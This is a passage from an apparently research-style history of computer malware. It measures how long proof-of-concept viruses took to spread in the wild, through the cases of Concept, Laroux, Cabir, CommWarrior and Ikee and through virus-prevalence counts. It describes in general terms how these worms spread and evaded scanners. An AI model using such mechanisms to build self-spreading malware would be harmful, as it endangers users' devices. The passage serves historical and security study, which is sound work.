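F-Secure's account also has a problem, because the version of the study now online includes the complete virus. McNamara can't have published that version in 1994 and still kept the virus secret. Either he first published a version without the code, or F-Secure misdated the study. Still, F-Secure objected to the virus's release and is specific about when and why it happened. O'Reilly gives only a single sentence and could easily have confused writing the virus with releasing it. DMV most likely became public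 only after Concept.

If so, Concept's author could have seen DMV only through a private copy. But a study without code might have been enough, because a competent Word programmer would have needed little beyond the method. DMV consists of one macro that runs when a document closes, while Concept uses several and relies on opening a document and on the Save As command. These differences are only weak evidence that Concept's author worked independently, since someone adapting DMV could have made those changes. Both viruses save documents as templates, but any virus for that version of Word had to do so. Whether Concept's author knew of McNamara's work is unknown, but on balance it seems unlikely.

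### Concept in the wild

In his July 1996 article *Concept*, Joe Wells says he first saw a description of the Concept virus on 9 August 1995, when the antivirus researcher Sarah Gordon posted one to her colleagues. Wells compiled the WildList, a regular list of viruses that researchers had found in the wild, so he was well placed to know. Gordon published a full analysis in the magazine *Virus Bulletin* in September 1995.

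When a user opened an infected document, Concept copied itself into the global template and displayed a box containing the number 1. The author apparently meant the box to count generations of copies, but saved the count under one name and looked it up under another, so the number never rose. A working counter would have recorded how many copies separated each infection from the original, which could have helped date the release.

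After that, Concept infected each document that the user saved with Save As. Virus Bulletin (1995) noted that the virus would therefore spread fairly slowly through a person's existing documents. Concept ran on Windows and Macintosh computers that had a version of Word with English macro commands. Its PayLoad macro never ran and held only the comment "That's enough to prove my point."

Concept should be counted as a wild virus when measuring the lag, whatever its author intended. The comment makes it sound like a proof of concept, and CIAC described it as a working demonstration, but it did not tell users what it was doing and was already on other people's machines when researchers first described it.

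Compact discs helped the virus spread early on. In October 1995 Virus Bulletin reported that Microsoft had finally admitted sending the virus to computer manufacturers on a disc for testing software with Windows 95, though nobody knew how many copies had gone out. At the end of September, a British company called ServerWare had sent a disc with seven infected documents to more than 5,500 users of Windows NT. It then contacted all of them and shipped a clean replacement. Wells names Microsoft and Digital Equipment Corporation as the distributors and does not mention ServerWare. Both accounts could be right, since several companies could have shipped infected documents, but the details are most certain for the Microsoft test disc and the ServerWare disc.

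Arthur's article in The Independent, *Following the wrong script*, reports "industry whispers" that a Microsoft contractor wrote Concept and that it escaped by accident on the company's disc. Microsoft never confirmed this, though Arthur thinks the signs point that way. *Introduction to Macro Viruses* also suggests that "perhaps" a Microsoft employee was responsible.

An infected disc is poor evidence of authorship, since ServerWare shipped the same virus and nobody concluded that ServerWare had written it. According to Virus Bulletin (1996), Microsoft distributed another macro virus, Wazzu, on its website and two more discs in autumn 1996, so infected documents could evidently get past its checks through carelessness. Concept's programming style is also weak evidence. One trade paper reported that a professional Hungarian programmer had written it, and Virus Bulletin traced the mistake to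 the virus's use of "Hungarian" notation, a way of naming variables that came from Microsoft. Programmers using Microsoft's tools commonly used this notation, so the author could have been a Microsoft contractor or one of many other people. If the story is true, Concept was an escaped experiment like Dellinger's virus on the Apple II.

### How common macro viruses became

Virus Bulletin published a monthly table of virus incidents reported to it. Concept ranked tenth in August 1995, with 5 of 138 reports (3.6 per cent). In September 1996 it had 42 of 166 (25.3 per cent), more than three times as many as the next virus. According to Wells, it had headed the table since March 1996.

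If each month's reports were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for Concept's share of reported incidents would be roughly 2 to 8 per cent for August 1995 and 19 to 32 per cent for September 1996, and chance could not explain the rise. But the reports were not a random sample, and people may have been keener to report a new kind of virus than a familiar one. The figures also don't show what share of computers Concept infected.

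Wells wrote in July 1996 that no macro virus other than Concept had become common. By September, Imposter was third in the table with 11 reports. Together, Concept, Imposter, NPad, Nuclear and Wazzu accounted for at least 57 of the 166 reports, about a third, only 13 months after Concept first appeared in the table.

Bezroukov (1997), in *Macro Viruses*, says Concept was in sharp decline by the end of 1997 but gives no figures. Other macro viruses more than replaced it. Muttik put their number at about 5,000 in 1999, when they were the most prevalent kind of virus.

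### Excel as a second measurement

McNamara also wrote a version of DMV for Excel. It worked in much the same way, copying itself to Excel's global macro file when the user closed an infected spreadsheet. Muttik dates both versions to December 1994. In his own paper, though, McNamara mentions only "preliminary research" suggesting that Excel had even more vulnerabilities than Word. It seems unlikely that he would put it that way if he had already written an Excel virus, so he may have finished it later. It existed by 7 February 1996, when CIAC described it.

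The first Excel virus found in the wild was Laroux. Published dates for it range from 1995 to July 1996. The later date is almost certainly right for its discovery, though it could have circulated unnoticed in 1995. CIAC's bulletin of February 1996 listed McNamara's demonstration as the only Excel virus. Gordon's analysis of Laroux appeared in Virus Bulletin in August 1996, and Infoplease's *Computer Virus Timeline* also gives 1996. In November, Krukov (1996) wrote that Laroux's appearance in the wild had shocked many antivirus researchers, even though they had expected an Excel virus.

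Laroux spread more slowly than Concept at first. Virus Bulletin's table for September 1996 does not include it, even among the viruses with a single report. It seems to have spread more widely later, although Arthur claims that Excel viruses never caught on, partly because people seldom swap spreadsheets. In 1999 Muttik described it as very common for a clean spreadsheet to contain the word "laroux" many times in its unused space, which would be unlikely if the virus had stayed rare.

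### The lags for Word and Excel

| Starting point | End point | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highland's paper, 1989 | Concept first described, August 1995 | About 6 years |
| DMV for Word, December 1994 | Concept first described, August 1995 | Just under 8 months |
| DMV for Word, December 1994 | Concept outbreak, between August 1995 and March 1996 | 8 to 15 months |
| DMV for Excel, between December 1994 and February 1996 | Laroux in the wild, July 1996 | 5 to 19 months |

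The six years between Highland's paper and a macro virus in the wild could be about five and a half to six and a half, depending on the month of publication. This period starts from an idea rather than a working virus, so it is not a lag in the sense used here. Muttik's remark that the possibility of a Lotus 1-2-3 macro virus "was proved long ago" may imply that somebody had a working one in the 1980s. If so, the lag for macro viruses in general would also be several years.

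The date of Concept's outbreak is uncertain because all five incidents in August 1995 might have come straight from infected discs, with no spread from one user to another. That explanation is no longer believable by March 1996, when Concept topped the table.

The eight-month lag for Word also overstates how much warning the public had. If McNamara released DMV only after Concept's discovery, the public had no warning from it. DMV's Excel version was public at least five months before Laroux, so Laroux's author could have studied it. F-Secure had objected that McNamara's release would inspire new viruses, but whether it inspired Laroux is unknown.

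### Why Word, and why 1995?

Lotus 1-2-3 was widespread, and researchers knew that its macros could in principle copy themselves, but no epidemic followed. Muttik's explanation is that the macro language was simple and could reach files only through the program's menus, so users would have seen the infection happening on their screens. (*Introduction to Macro Viruses* gives the same explanation in nearly the same words, so it is not independent support.) If most victims notice and remove a virus before it can copy itself, its reproduction number will be below one, however many people use the program.

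CIAC instead treats automatic execution as the feature that makes a macro virus possible, and contrasts it with keystroke playback in early versions of 1-2-3. The two explanations are compatible, since a Word virus both started without a command from the user and copied itself out of the user's sight. Under both explanations, neither the popularity of a program nor knowledge of the idea was enough to produce an outbreak.

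Globe's *Macro viruses pose a growing threat* (2000) blames Microsoft for letting documents store macros and for running those macros when a file opened. Storage was necessary, because a document shared without its macros would have infected nobody. But storage can't fully explain the difference from 1-2-3 if macros there could also travel between files.

These features explain why the outbreak happened in Word, but they explain its timing in 1995 less well. McNamara noticed that one of Microsoft's methods for switching off automatic macros applied to every version of Word for Windows since the first, which went on sale in 1989. Martin (1996), in *MS WORD 6.x MACRO VIRUSES FAQ V2.0*, thought the macro languages of the early versions were similar enough to Word 6's to be a concern. So Word had much of what a virus needed for about five years, but there are no reports that anyone wrote one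 in that time.

Word's growing popularity may explain part of the lag. Martin lists a virus for Ami Pro, a less popular word processor, and Muttik still classed it as experimental in 1999. This is consistent with the idea that a macro virus needs many users, though Ami Pro differed from Word in other ways. As with the IBM PC, more users also meant more potential virus writers.

Email probably affected how fast the outbreak spread. Gordon presents her analyses as the first demonstration that viruses could spread by email, contrary to the prevailing opinion. Concept could not send itself, but users unknowingly attached infected documents to their messages. Martin observed that many office workers never exchanged programs but regularly exchanged documents, and that some online services and mail programs opened Word documents automatically. Infected documents also travelled on floppy disks, and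 nobody seems to have measured how much of the spread each route caused. Spreadsheets could travel by the same routes, but if Arthur is right that people shared them less often, that would help explain Laroux's slower start.

Antivirus software gave little protection in the first year. Many scanners checked only programs, not documents, according to Martin, and the documentation for one leading scanner still stated in December 1995 that data files could not infect a system. Part of the problem was that Word's file format was far more complex than an ordinary program's, so companies had to rewrite much of their software to search it. Wells reports that in July 1996, 8 of the 24 scanners that Virus Bulletin tested still missed Concept on their default settings. These failures would have let each infection last longer and produce more copies. But scanners had already been skipping documents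 for years before 1995, so this weakness helps explain the outbreak's size but not its timing.

There may also have been few people likely to write a macro virus. When Gordon surveyed virus writers, some time before 1996, she estimated that fewer than 100 were active. According to McNamara, most virus writers worked in assembly language, which controls the processor directly, and had neglected office applications. He was surprised that nobody had documented a macro virus before he did, given how easy it was.

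Events after Concept support this explanation. By February 1996, six months after Concept's discovery, CIAC was describing three more Word viruses in the wild, named Nuclear, Colors and Hot, after years with none. Word had not changed much in those six months, but virus writers now had a working example, and Bezroukov noted that its techniques were simple to understand and easy to modify. DMV became public at about the same time and may have contributed, but Concept was on far more machines. Highland's paper had been available for six years without any comparable effect.

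## Case history: phone malware, 2000 to 2009

In June 2004 antivirus companies received Cabir, the first worm that could spread from phone to phone. Its author had written it as a demonstration. By October it was on ordinary users' phones in Singapore. Several security companies warned that a global outbreak might follow, but by 2009 no phone worm had caused one.

Malware for handheld computers had appeared four years earlier. In August 2000, a trojan posing as a pirated copy of Liberty, a program for Palm organisers, deleted all the applications on the device. Its author told CBS News that he had not meant it to become public. The first Palm virus, Phage, followed in September. The Register's *First Palm virus isolated* (2000) reported that Phage infected applications and, according to F-Secure, could spread between Palms over an infrared link. Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure told reporter Daniel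 Sorid that he expected virus writers to share and improve it. Phage did not seem to have spread widely at the time.

### How Cabir passed from phone to phone

On 14 June 2004 a Spanish virus collector known as VirusBuster emailed a file named caribe.sis to the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. According to Kaspersky's *Mobile Malware Evolution*, the company's analysts had never seen anything like it. Within hours they had worked out that it was a worm for Symbian, the most common operating system on smartphones, and the next day they confirmed this on a Nokia phone. The worm's author called himself Vallez and belonged to 29A, a group that wrote viruses to show that new kinds of system could be infected.

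*Cabirn Fever* (Ferrie and Ször, 2004) describes how the Cabir worm spread. The worm searched for devices with Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. It then connected to the first one it found and sent a copy of itself as an installation file. It did not check the type of device, so it would also try to infect a printer or a mouse. Only phones with Nokia's Series 60 software could run it.

The owner of the receiving phone had to accept the incoming connection, accept a warning that the phone could not verify the program's supplier, and approve the installation. The warning was little help because phones displayed it for any program that did not come from Symbian, even a signed one.

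Phone users found it hard to refuse an infected file. When Hypponen (2006, *Malware Goes Mobile*) asked victims why they had pressed "yes", many replied that they had pressed "no" at first but the question had reappeared immediately. They could not use the phone until they accepted the file or moved out of range, and few realised that moving away would help.

The original Cabir also had a flaw that slowed its spread. When F-Secure (2004) tested it in a room shielded against radio waves, the worm locked on to one phone each time it started and looked for another only after a restart. A newly infected phone usually locked on to the phone that had infected it, so the two kept signalling only to each other. The new phone could infect a third only if the first had moved out of range before the worm finished installing, as might happen when two people passed in a busy street.

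To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one in ten of the devices Cabir locked on to was a Series 60 phone, and that one in five owners accepted all three prompts. An infected phone would then have to restart about 50 times, finding a new device each time, to infect one other phone on average. Most owners would probably have noticed their battery draining long before that.

Two variants found on 26 December 2004, Cabir.H and Cabir.I, removed the limit by sending copies to a phone while it was in range and then moving on to the next. According to F-Secure's *News from the Lab* (2004), they could therefore spread quite rapidly wherever people moved about. Nobody seems to have measured how much faster they spread in practice. The original Cabir was still infecting phones in January 2005, when Kaspersky's analysts found it on the phone of a woman who worked in their building and had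 accepted a file on the Moscow metro.

### Sightings in the wild

| Date | Countries where Cabir had been seen | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Philippines, unconfirmed | F-Secure |
| 3 October 2004 | Singapore, plus the earlier Philippine reports | F-Secure |
| 24 November 2004 | 6 | F-Secure |
| 27–28 December 2004 | 7 or 8 | Kaspersky (7), F-Secure (8) |
| Mid-February 2005 | 12, now including the United States | F-Secure |
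| June 2005 | Over 30 | Kaspersky |
| September 2005 | 24 | F-Secure and Kaspersky combined |

The best date for the first confirmed sighting is 3 October 2004, when F-Secure announced a report from Singapore and contrasted it with the unconfirmed reports from the Philippines in August. Three days later the company described the worm as "now in the wild" and released a removal tool. The confirmed sighting came about three and a half months after the first working proof of concept.

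The true lag was probably shorter. Kaspersky wrote in 2006 that the first Philippine infections came only a month after the June sample, and the Philippines came first in F-Secure's list of confirmed countries by November. If those early reports were right, the lag was one or two months, but F-Secure could not confirm them at the time, so the Singapore date is safer.

The first American case came in mid-February 2005. Gray (2005) reported in *Cabir Hits U.S* that F-Secure had found Cabir.H and Cabir.I in Santa Monica, California, about seven weeks after the two variants were discovered. By then, according to F-Secure (2005), people walking around central Moscow with Bluetooth on were commonly offered the worm.

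Kaspersky's *Cabir's first year*, published in June 2005, reported the worm in over 30 countries, but the list that Kaspersky and F-Secure later compiled for September names only 24. The higher figure may include unverified reports. One infected traveller was enough to put a country on the list, so the number of countries is a poor guide to how many phones had the worm.

### How an unreleased worm got out

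Nobody has identified the person who first released Cabir, and accounts differ on how that person obtained it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Mobile Phone Virus Goes Wild* (2004) reported that 29A had sent an unreleased sample to antivirus companies. Kaspersky had expected the virus to stay in those companies' collections, but later concluded that other virus writers had also received copies. According to Hypponen, Cabir's author posted it on a website, and others downloaded it and released it in Southeast Asia.

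The accounts agree that people outside the antivirus companies had working copies. Hypponen may have partly confused two events, since the only mention of a web page in F-Secure's log for December 2004 concerns the writer of Cabir.H and Cabir.I. But the author could also have posted the original, and the 2006 article is quite specific about it.

The release could have been accidental. Anyone who tried the file on a phone would have started a worm that immediately searched for other phones, which is why F-Secure's researchers took their first samples to a bomb shelter under the office. A curious owner who tried it at home and then took the phone to work could have started the spread, much as Dellinger's friends had with his Apple II virus. No direct evidence supports this, but it would have been an easy mistake to make.

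The source code came out separately, about six months later. In late December F-Secure realised that somebody had built the new variants from the original code, which its researchers had never seen. Naraine (2004), in *Source Code for Cabir Cell Phone Worm Released*, reported that a member of a virus-writing group had posted the code on the Internet. Naraine also quotes Aleks Gostev of Kaspersky, who was less definite but thought that 29A had planned to publish the code in its next electronic journal and that someone had obtained it early.

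Cabir was already in seven or eight countries when its source code leaked, so the leak cannot explain how the worm first reached the public, but it did make the worm easier to improve. Earlier variants had mostly changed file names and messages, which required only a copy of the finished program. Removing the one-phone limit was much easier with the source code. A Brazilian programmer, Marcos Velasco, sent several Cabir variants to antivirus companies in the last week of December. His own worm, Lasco, which also infected installation files, appeared in January. He said he had written all of Lasco himself, but Kaspersky printed its Bluetooth routine beside Cabir's, and the two are very similar.

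Cabir's outbreak is certainly linked to its proof of concept, because the demonstration worm itself spread, whereas it is unknown whether the people who wrote Brain, Concept and the Morris worm had learned from earlier demonstrations. Cabir's lag therefore measures how long someone took to release a finished worm. That is a much smaller task than turning a paper into a program, so a lag of years would have been surprising.

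### CommWarrior and Ikee

CommWarrior could spread over Bluetooth and by sending itself in multimedia messages (MMS), which carry files as well as text and can reach a phone in any country. It had been in the wild for at least two months before antivirus companies first received it in March 2005. Users in the Netherlands and Serbia had described infections on message boards in January. Kaspersky blamed the delay on weak contact between phone users and antivirus companies, since phone users were less likely than PC users to suspect a virus when something odd happened.

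No one is known to have demonstrated an MMS worm before CommWarrior, so for that kind of worm there was no lag. If Cabir is counted as the proof of concept for phone worms in general, the lag was about seven months. Cabir's author considered using MMS but decided against it, partly because the worm could not tell which phones could run it and each message would cost the victim money. CommWarrior's author, who signed as e10d0r and was probably Russian, was evidently not deterred by the cost to victims. It is unknown whether e10d0r had studied Cabir or read its author's remarks about MMS.

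By September 2005 the two companies had found CommWarrior in 22 countries, nearly as many as Cabir, though it had started later. Kaspersky also obtained something much rarer, a series of counts from one large Russian phone company that was scanning its MMS traffic:

| Period in 2006 | Messages carrying CommWarrior |
|---|---|
| 11–17 June | 5,183 |
| 18–24 June | 6,352 |
| 25 June–1 July | 5,320 |
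| 1–7 July | 5,541 |

The counts changed little over the month, so at least on this network the worm was neither dying out nor growing quickly. The counts don't show how many phones were infected. If each infected phone sent 50 messages a week (an invented figure), little more than a hundred phones would account for the traffic. At the phone company's request, Kaspersky left out the total number of messages, so the share that carried the worm is unknown.

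Ikee, which appeared in November 2009, was the first iPhone worm known to have spread in the wild. It infected only phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, installed a program for logging in remotely, and left the standard password unchanged. It didn't need the owner's consent to infect those phones. The worm, written by an Australian student, replaced the phone's background picture with a photograph of the singer Rick Astley. Earlier that month, a Dutch hacker had used the same password to break into iPhones and demand money from their owners. That attack demonstrated the weakness but did not involve a self-copying program. There seems to have been no earlier proof of concept for an iPhone worm, so Ikee has no positive lag either.

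The first version stayed mostly in Australia because it searched mainly the network addresses of Australian phone companies. A more harmful version, which received commands from a remote server, appeared in the Netherlands later that month. No reliable count of infections exists for either version, but unmodified iPhones were safe from both.

### A short lag, and then no epidemic

| Starting point | End point | Lag |
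|---|---|---|
| Cabir, June 2004 | Unconfirmed infections in the Philippines, July or August 2004 | 1 to 2 months |
| Cabir, June 2004 | First confirmed sighting, Singapore, October 2004 | 3½ months |
| Cabir, June 2004 | Outbreak, probably by February 2005 | About 8 months or less |
| Cabir, June 2004 | Mass epidemic among phones | None by late 2009, so over 5 years |

The outbreak date is a matter of judgement. People in central Moscow were repeatedly offered Cabir, which suggests that many phones there were infected, and it is hard to explain all those infections unless the worm was spreading from phone to phone. But trojan horses were also putting Cabir on new phones. By 2006 more than half the variants in several trojan families contained a copy of it, and a worm with a reproduction number below one can survive for years if something keeps reintroducing it. The chains of infection in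 Moscow may therefore have been shorter than the repeated offers suggest.

An outbreak can also be small. Here a mass epidemic means an outbreak that reaches a large share of the devices a worm could infect, as Concept may have done among Word users. Cabir's best-known local outbreak came at the world athletics championships in Helsinki in August 2005. The stadium's operators put warnings on the big screen, and F-Secure helped clean visitors' phones. Kaspersky described the spread there as extremely fast, but neither company published a count of infected phones.

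In *Status of cell phone malware in 2007*, Hypponen (2007) still described phone malware as "little more than a nuisance". Two years later Kaspersky looked back at the conditions for an all-out attack on smartphone users and concluded that the attack "did not occur". Hypponen's employer and Kaspersky both sold protection for phones, so they had little reason to play down any epidemic they saw.

### Why did the worms stay small?

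Bluetooth's short range, about 10 to 15 metres, limited Cabir, which could travel between cities only when someone carried an infected phone. CommWarrior did not have this limit, but it never caused a mass epidemic either, so range can be only part of the explanation.

The need for the user's consent is a better explanation. Both worms required it, and according to Hypponen, none of the roughly 360 pieces of phone malware known by 2007 got in through a security flaw. Kaspersky objected that people would accept almost anything. Email worms such as Mydoom and NetSky had caused global epidemics even though victims had to open an attachment from a stranger.

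I think consent was a bigger obstacle on phones than on PCs, even if phone owners were just as careless, because phone worms had fewer chances to spread. Suppose one recipient in a thousand opens an infected attachment. An email worm that sends 5,000 copies from each machine infects five new victims on average. A worm that reaches only a few dozen suitable phones needs a far higher acceptance rate to keep spreading.

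Phones that could run the worms were also scarce. About 20 million phones ran Symbian in December 2004, roughly 1% of the little over two billion mobile phones of all kinds that Hypponen counted in 2006. If CommWarrior sent itself to 100 random mobile numbers, only about one would belong to a Symbian phone, and its owner would still have to accept the file. Smartphone owners probably knew more smartphone owners than chance would suggest, which would have helped the worm. In a model of phone viruses that Wang and colleagues published in 2009, the operating system's market share is decisive.

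In 2009 Kaspersky offered a different explanation, that Symbian had lost its clear lead as Windows Mobile, BlackBerry and the iPhone gained users, so no single program could reach most smartphones. This may explain why virus writers lost interest after about 2007, but not why Cabir and CommWarrior stayed small before then, when about 70 per cent of smartphones ran Symbian. They stayed small because few people had a smartphone.

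Code signing also came too late to explain the first two years. From 2006, new Series 60 phones limited what a program could do unless it carried a recognised digital signature. They also could not run programs built for older versions, so Cabir and CommWarrior could not infect them. This must have left the two worms fewer phones to infect as people replaced their old ones. Signing did not keep out all malware, since Hypponen found that some spying programs for the new phones had obtained a "Symbian Signed" signature.

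Phone companies could also stop worms that spread by multimedia message, because every such message passed through their equipment. By 2006 some Russian companies were scanning messages there. Bluetooth transfers had no central point where anyone could scan them. The effect of scanning on CommWarrior is hard to judge because the published counts do not show what happened before scanning began.

The last explanation is that malware writers found a better way to make money. A text message to a premium-rate number costs the phone's owner money, and the owner of the number receives part of the charge. The trojan horse RedBrowser, found in February 2006, sent messages costing about five dollars each. In May 2007 a family called Viver sent them as often as every five minutes, at up to seven dollars each. Neither copied itself, and people downloaded them because they looked useful.

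Many of these trojans used Java, which ran on ordinary mobile phones as well as smartphones, so they did not depend on any one operating system becoming dominant. In 2006 Kaspersky knew of two families that sent paid messages without consent, and by August 2009 it knew of 32. Kaspersky listed 75 families discovered between those dates and described only three as spreading by Bluetooth or messages, and three more as spreading on memory cards. A worm would have reached victims without advertising, but it would have been harder to write and more likely to alert the phone companies.

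The number of hobbyists may also have been shrinking. In November 2004 F-Secure reported that a Russian court had convicted one member of 29A, that Czech police had raided another, and that two more had announced they were leaving. Hypponen described the group as defunct by 2007. Its members had written worms to be first, which mattered less to people who wrote malware for money.

The scarcity of suitable phones and the need for user consent seem to best explain the limited spread of phone worms from 2004 to 2006, because both applied to Cabir and CommWarrior from the start. Signing, the divided market and paid-message fraud better explain why nobody produced a much more successful worm once smartphones had become common. The evidence does not allow a more exact division, because several of these conditions changed at about the same time and there were too few worms to compare.

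### The warnings of 2004 to 2006

Some of the warnings were right. In October 2004 F-Secure expected Cabir to reach other continents by air, and four months later it was in California. Gostev predicted many new versions after the source code leaked, and they appeared. *The malware attack against mobile phones is mounting* (2004), an article that recommended F-Secure's own phone scanner, forecast trojan horses in games and other applications that would run up false bills and steal data. This forecast was fairly accurate for the next five years.

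Forecasts of self-spreading malware were much less accurate. In 2006 Kaspersky wrote that the stream of new programs threatened to become a "torrent", and that MMS would inevitably become the most common way for phone malware to spread. It also warned that a worm could cause a global outbreak if it used a flaw in Windows Mobile to start without the owner's help. Hypponen compared phone malware to the PC viruses of 1988, which many experts had wrongly dismissed, and thought there was little time to act. By 2009 MMS worms were rare and the global outbreak had not happened.

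The companies often measured the threat by counting malicious programs, but growth in that number was a poor guide to how many phones were infected. Hypponen pointed out that the number of malicious programs for smartphones had grown from one to more than 200 in two years, roughly as fast as the number of PC viruses after Brain. But many were slight alterations of the same few programs, and the total depended on who was counting. Kaspersky listed 170 variants in August 2006, while Hypponen counted more than 300 a few months later. Kaspersky's count had trebled to 514 by August 2009, with no mass epidemic.

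The warnings may also have helped prevent the outbreak they predicted. Hypponen had urged phone companies to filter MMS traffic and manufacturers to make phones more secure, and some did. The scarcity of suitable phones would have limited the early worms anyway, but Symbian phones with stricter security arrived just as smartphones were becoming common. A forecaster who counts the predicted global outbreak as a false alarm should allow for the warnings' possible effect.

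Phone malware became a serious problem for ordinary users only later. Sophos (2014) dated this to the previous couple of years, about eight years after Cabir. By then the company had collected more than 650,000 pieces of malware for Android, which was not yet on sale when Vallez wrote his worm.

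## Beyond the three cases: demonstrations that never spread and flaws that became worms within days

Brain, Concept and Cabir have detailed histories because they spread. A demonstration that led to nothing usually leaves only a sample in a collection and a press release or two. Lags taken only from the remembered cases therefore show how long an outbreak usually takes when one does come, but not how often one comes. In an invented example, researchers demonstrate ten kinds of virus in the same year, and three of them cause outbreaks, after two, four and six years. The average lag among those three is four years, but only two of the ten kinds spread within four years.

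### How many known viruses ever infected anyone?

IBM's virus laboratory was well placed to measure how many known viruses were infecting real machines, because it kept both a collection of viruses and a log of incidents. The incidents came from a fixed group of companies, whose staff recorded the date, the place, the virus and the number of infected machines. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, by Kephart and White, used the data up to 1991. Over the previous two years, the viruses seen in incidents had consistently made up 15 to 20 per cent of the collection, and most of those had appeared only once or twice. More than 600 had never appeared in an incident. These figures imply that IBM knew of somewhat over 700 viruses and had recorded perhaps 110 to 150 of them in incidents.

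The share of known viruses seen in real incidents then fell. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective*, put it at under 10 per cent of several thousand viruses for the PC's DOS operating system. By July 1997, according to *Getting Lucky*, there were well over 10,000 PC viruses, and fewer than 5 per cent had been seen in real incidents. So the number of known viruses grew more than tenfold in about six years, while the number seen in the wild grew perhaps two- to fourfold.

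Virus Bulletin's *The Real Virus Problem* (1993) gives a lower figure, under 2 per cent, but it covers viruses at large at the time, while IBM counted every virus it had ever encountered, including those that had since died out.

Joe Wells's WildList, begun in 1993, collected reports from contributors around the world of viruses their customers had found. A virus reached the main list only if at least two contributors reported it. The WildList's *PC Viruses in the Wild* (1995) has 106 viruses on the main list and 91 more from single contributors. In September 2002, *PC Viruses In-the-Wild* (Wells, 2002) had 198 on the main list and 358 more from single contributors.

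| Source | Period | Viruses seen in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Kephart and White | 1990–91 | 15–20% of those known, ever seen |
| Virus Bulletin | December 1993 | Under 2% of those known, at large at the time |
| The WildList | February 1995 | 197, of which 106 had two or more reporters |
| White, Kephart and Chess | 1995 | Under 10% of those known, ever seen |
| *Getting Lucky* | July 1997 | Under 5% of those known, ever seen |
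| Wells | September 2002 | 556, of which 198 had two or more reporters |

The two WildList totals don't measure growth, because the list had 16 contributors in 1995 and 70 in 2002, and the rules for removing old entries had changed.

### What the counts missed

IBM's sample covered several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large American companies that used antivirus software and reported incidents centrally. Kephart and White warned that universities, home users and less careful businesses might differ. A virus that circulated only among students swapping games might never have appeared in the log.

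The WildList had a wider reach but depended on someone sending in a sample. In *The WildList—Still Useful?*, Bontchev describes a Word virus called Groov that uploaded a small file to his employer's server every time it copied itself. The company received several hundred thousand of these files. An infected machine typically sent five to seven before its owner noticed, so Bontchev concluded that the virus had infected tens of thousands of machines. In the same period, the company received only two reports with samples that it could pass to the WildList.

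Users mostly reported viruses that their software could not handle. Alan Solomon once tested this by shipping a version of his antivirus product that could not remove Cascade, which people believed had nearly died out. He immediately received many reports of it. Reports surged on a larger scale in early 1992, when news stories warned that the Michelangelo virus would wipe millions of disks on 6 March. According to White, Kephart and Chess, incident reports reached record levels in the two weeks before that date because so many people were checking their machines. Those people found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. The predicted disaster did not happen.

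A place on the WildList also doesn't show that a virus was common. Michelangelo was the only virus that all 16 contributors reported in February 1995, but it was not among the ten most common in IBM's log for mid-1994 to mid-1995. Those ten caused more than two thirds of the incidents, and most of the hundred or so others appeared in only one incident each.

The list could also err in the other direction, because several contributors worked for partners or distributors of the same antivirus company, so one incident could produce two apparently independent reports. Gordon adds in *What is Wild?* that a virus might appear on the list two or even three months after its discovery at a user's site, which matters to anyone using listing dates to measure a short lag.

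These problems make the percentages rough but are unlikely to reverse the conclusion. Even if there had been three times as many wild viruses in 1997 as IBM saw, most known viruses would still have been zoo viruses. Under-reporting also can't account for all of the gap, because some viruses spread too poorly to survive. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes part of the gap to this, arguing that many viruses fell below the epidemic threshold.

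The counts become much less useful after the early 2000s. *The WildList is Dead, Long Live the WildList* (2007) reports that antivirus researchers at a workshop almost unanimously agreed that the list no longer measured how well a product protected its users. Harley and Lee wrote in *Call of the WildList* that self-replicating programs, the list's main subject, were by then only a small percentage of malware.

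Bontchev found hardly any viruses new to the WildList that researchers had known about for a long time before someone reported them in the wild. This is partly reporting bias, since users seldom reported old viruses, but it does suggest that a virus known only to researchers probably never will spread if it has not escaped within its first year or so.

This holds for individual viruses but not necessarily for kinds of virus. McNamara's Word virus, for example, stayed rare, while Concept, which used the same general method, became extremely common. Most of the 10,000 viruses known in 1997 were further examples of kinds that had already spread, so the 5 per cent figure can't be used as the chance that a new kind will cause an outbreak. Estimating that chance requires a list of first demonstrations, including those that were never followed by an outbreak.

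### First demonstrations with no known outbreak

Some such cases come from 29A, the group behind Cabir. Kaspersky's *Viruses move to mobile phones* (2004) credits the group with four earlier firsts: Cap, Stream, Donut and Rugrat.

The macro virus Cap did spread. It joined the WildList in May 1997, and ten contributors were still reporting it in September 2002. Kaspersky calls it the first macro virus to cause a global epidemic, which is hard to reconcile with Concept's spread a year earlier. Cap is therefore better seen as a successful example of an existing kind of virus.

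Stream, from 2000, used a Windows feature that lets one file hold several streams of data. It put itself in the main stream and moved the original program into a hidden one. Donut, from early 2002, was the first virus for programs built on Microsoft's .NET system. Neither appears on the September 2002 WildList, even among the viruses with a single reporter, though by then Stream had been out for two years and Donut for only about eight months. Criminals later wrote a good deal of malware in .NET, so Donut counts as a failure only if the class it demonstrated is defined as viruses that infect .NET programs.

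Rugrat, from May 2004, was the first virus for 64-bit Windows. The Register's *First 64-bit Windows virus sighted* (2004) says it was made to prove a point. It infected programs in its own folder and the folders below, and could reach another machine only if somebody copied an infected file. E-Commerce Times' *Rugrat* reports that only Symantec had received it, and likens it to the demonstrations that well-meaning hackers give to security companies. However, Virus Bulletin's *Virus calling* (2004) says researchers believed that the virus-writing group 29A had written it. eWeek attributes its low threat largely to the scarcity of 64-bit computers.

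A related virus, Shruggle, arrived before it had any hosts. It attacked Windows for AMD's 64-bit processors, and CDRinfo's *First Virus Aimed At AMD64 Processors Spotted* notes that Microsoft did not plan to release that version until the first half of 2005. In the following decade 64-bit Windows became standard, so a shortage of hosts cannot explain why no well-known outbreak of such a virus followed. The likelier reason is that 64-bit Windows also ran most 32-bit programs. Malware writers could reach the new machines with their existing 32-bit malware, so they had little reason to adopt Rugrat's method.

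In March 2006 Melanie Rieback and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam demonstrated a virus for RFID tags, the small radio chips that shops and airports attach to goods and luggage. The tag held text that a badly written database would execute as a command when storing it. The infected database then wrote the same text onto other tags. As with a prompt worm, the system treated data as instructions and passed them on. RFID viruses have had no known outbreak, even though the demonstration came more than 20 years after Cohen's and billions of tags are in use. There are fewer possible hosts than tags, though, because the virus also needed a database with the right flaw and equipment that both read and wrote tags.

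| Demonstration | Date | Possible reason for no outbreak |
|---|---|---|
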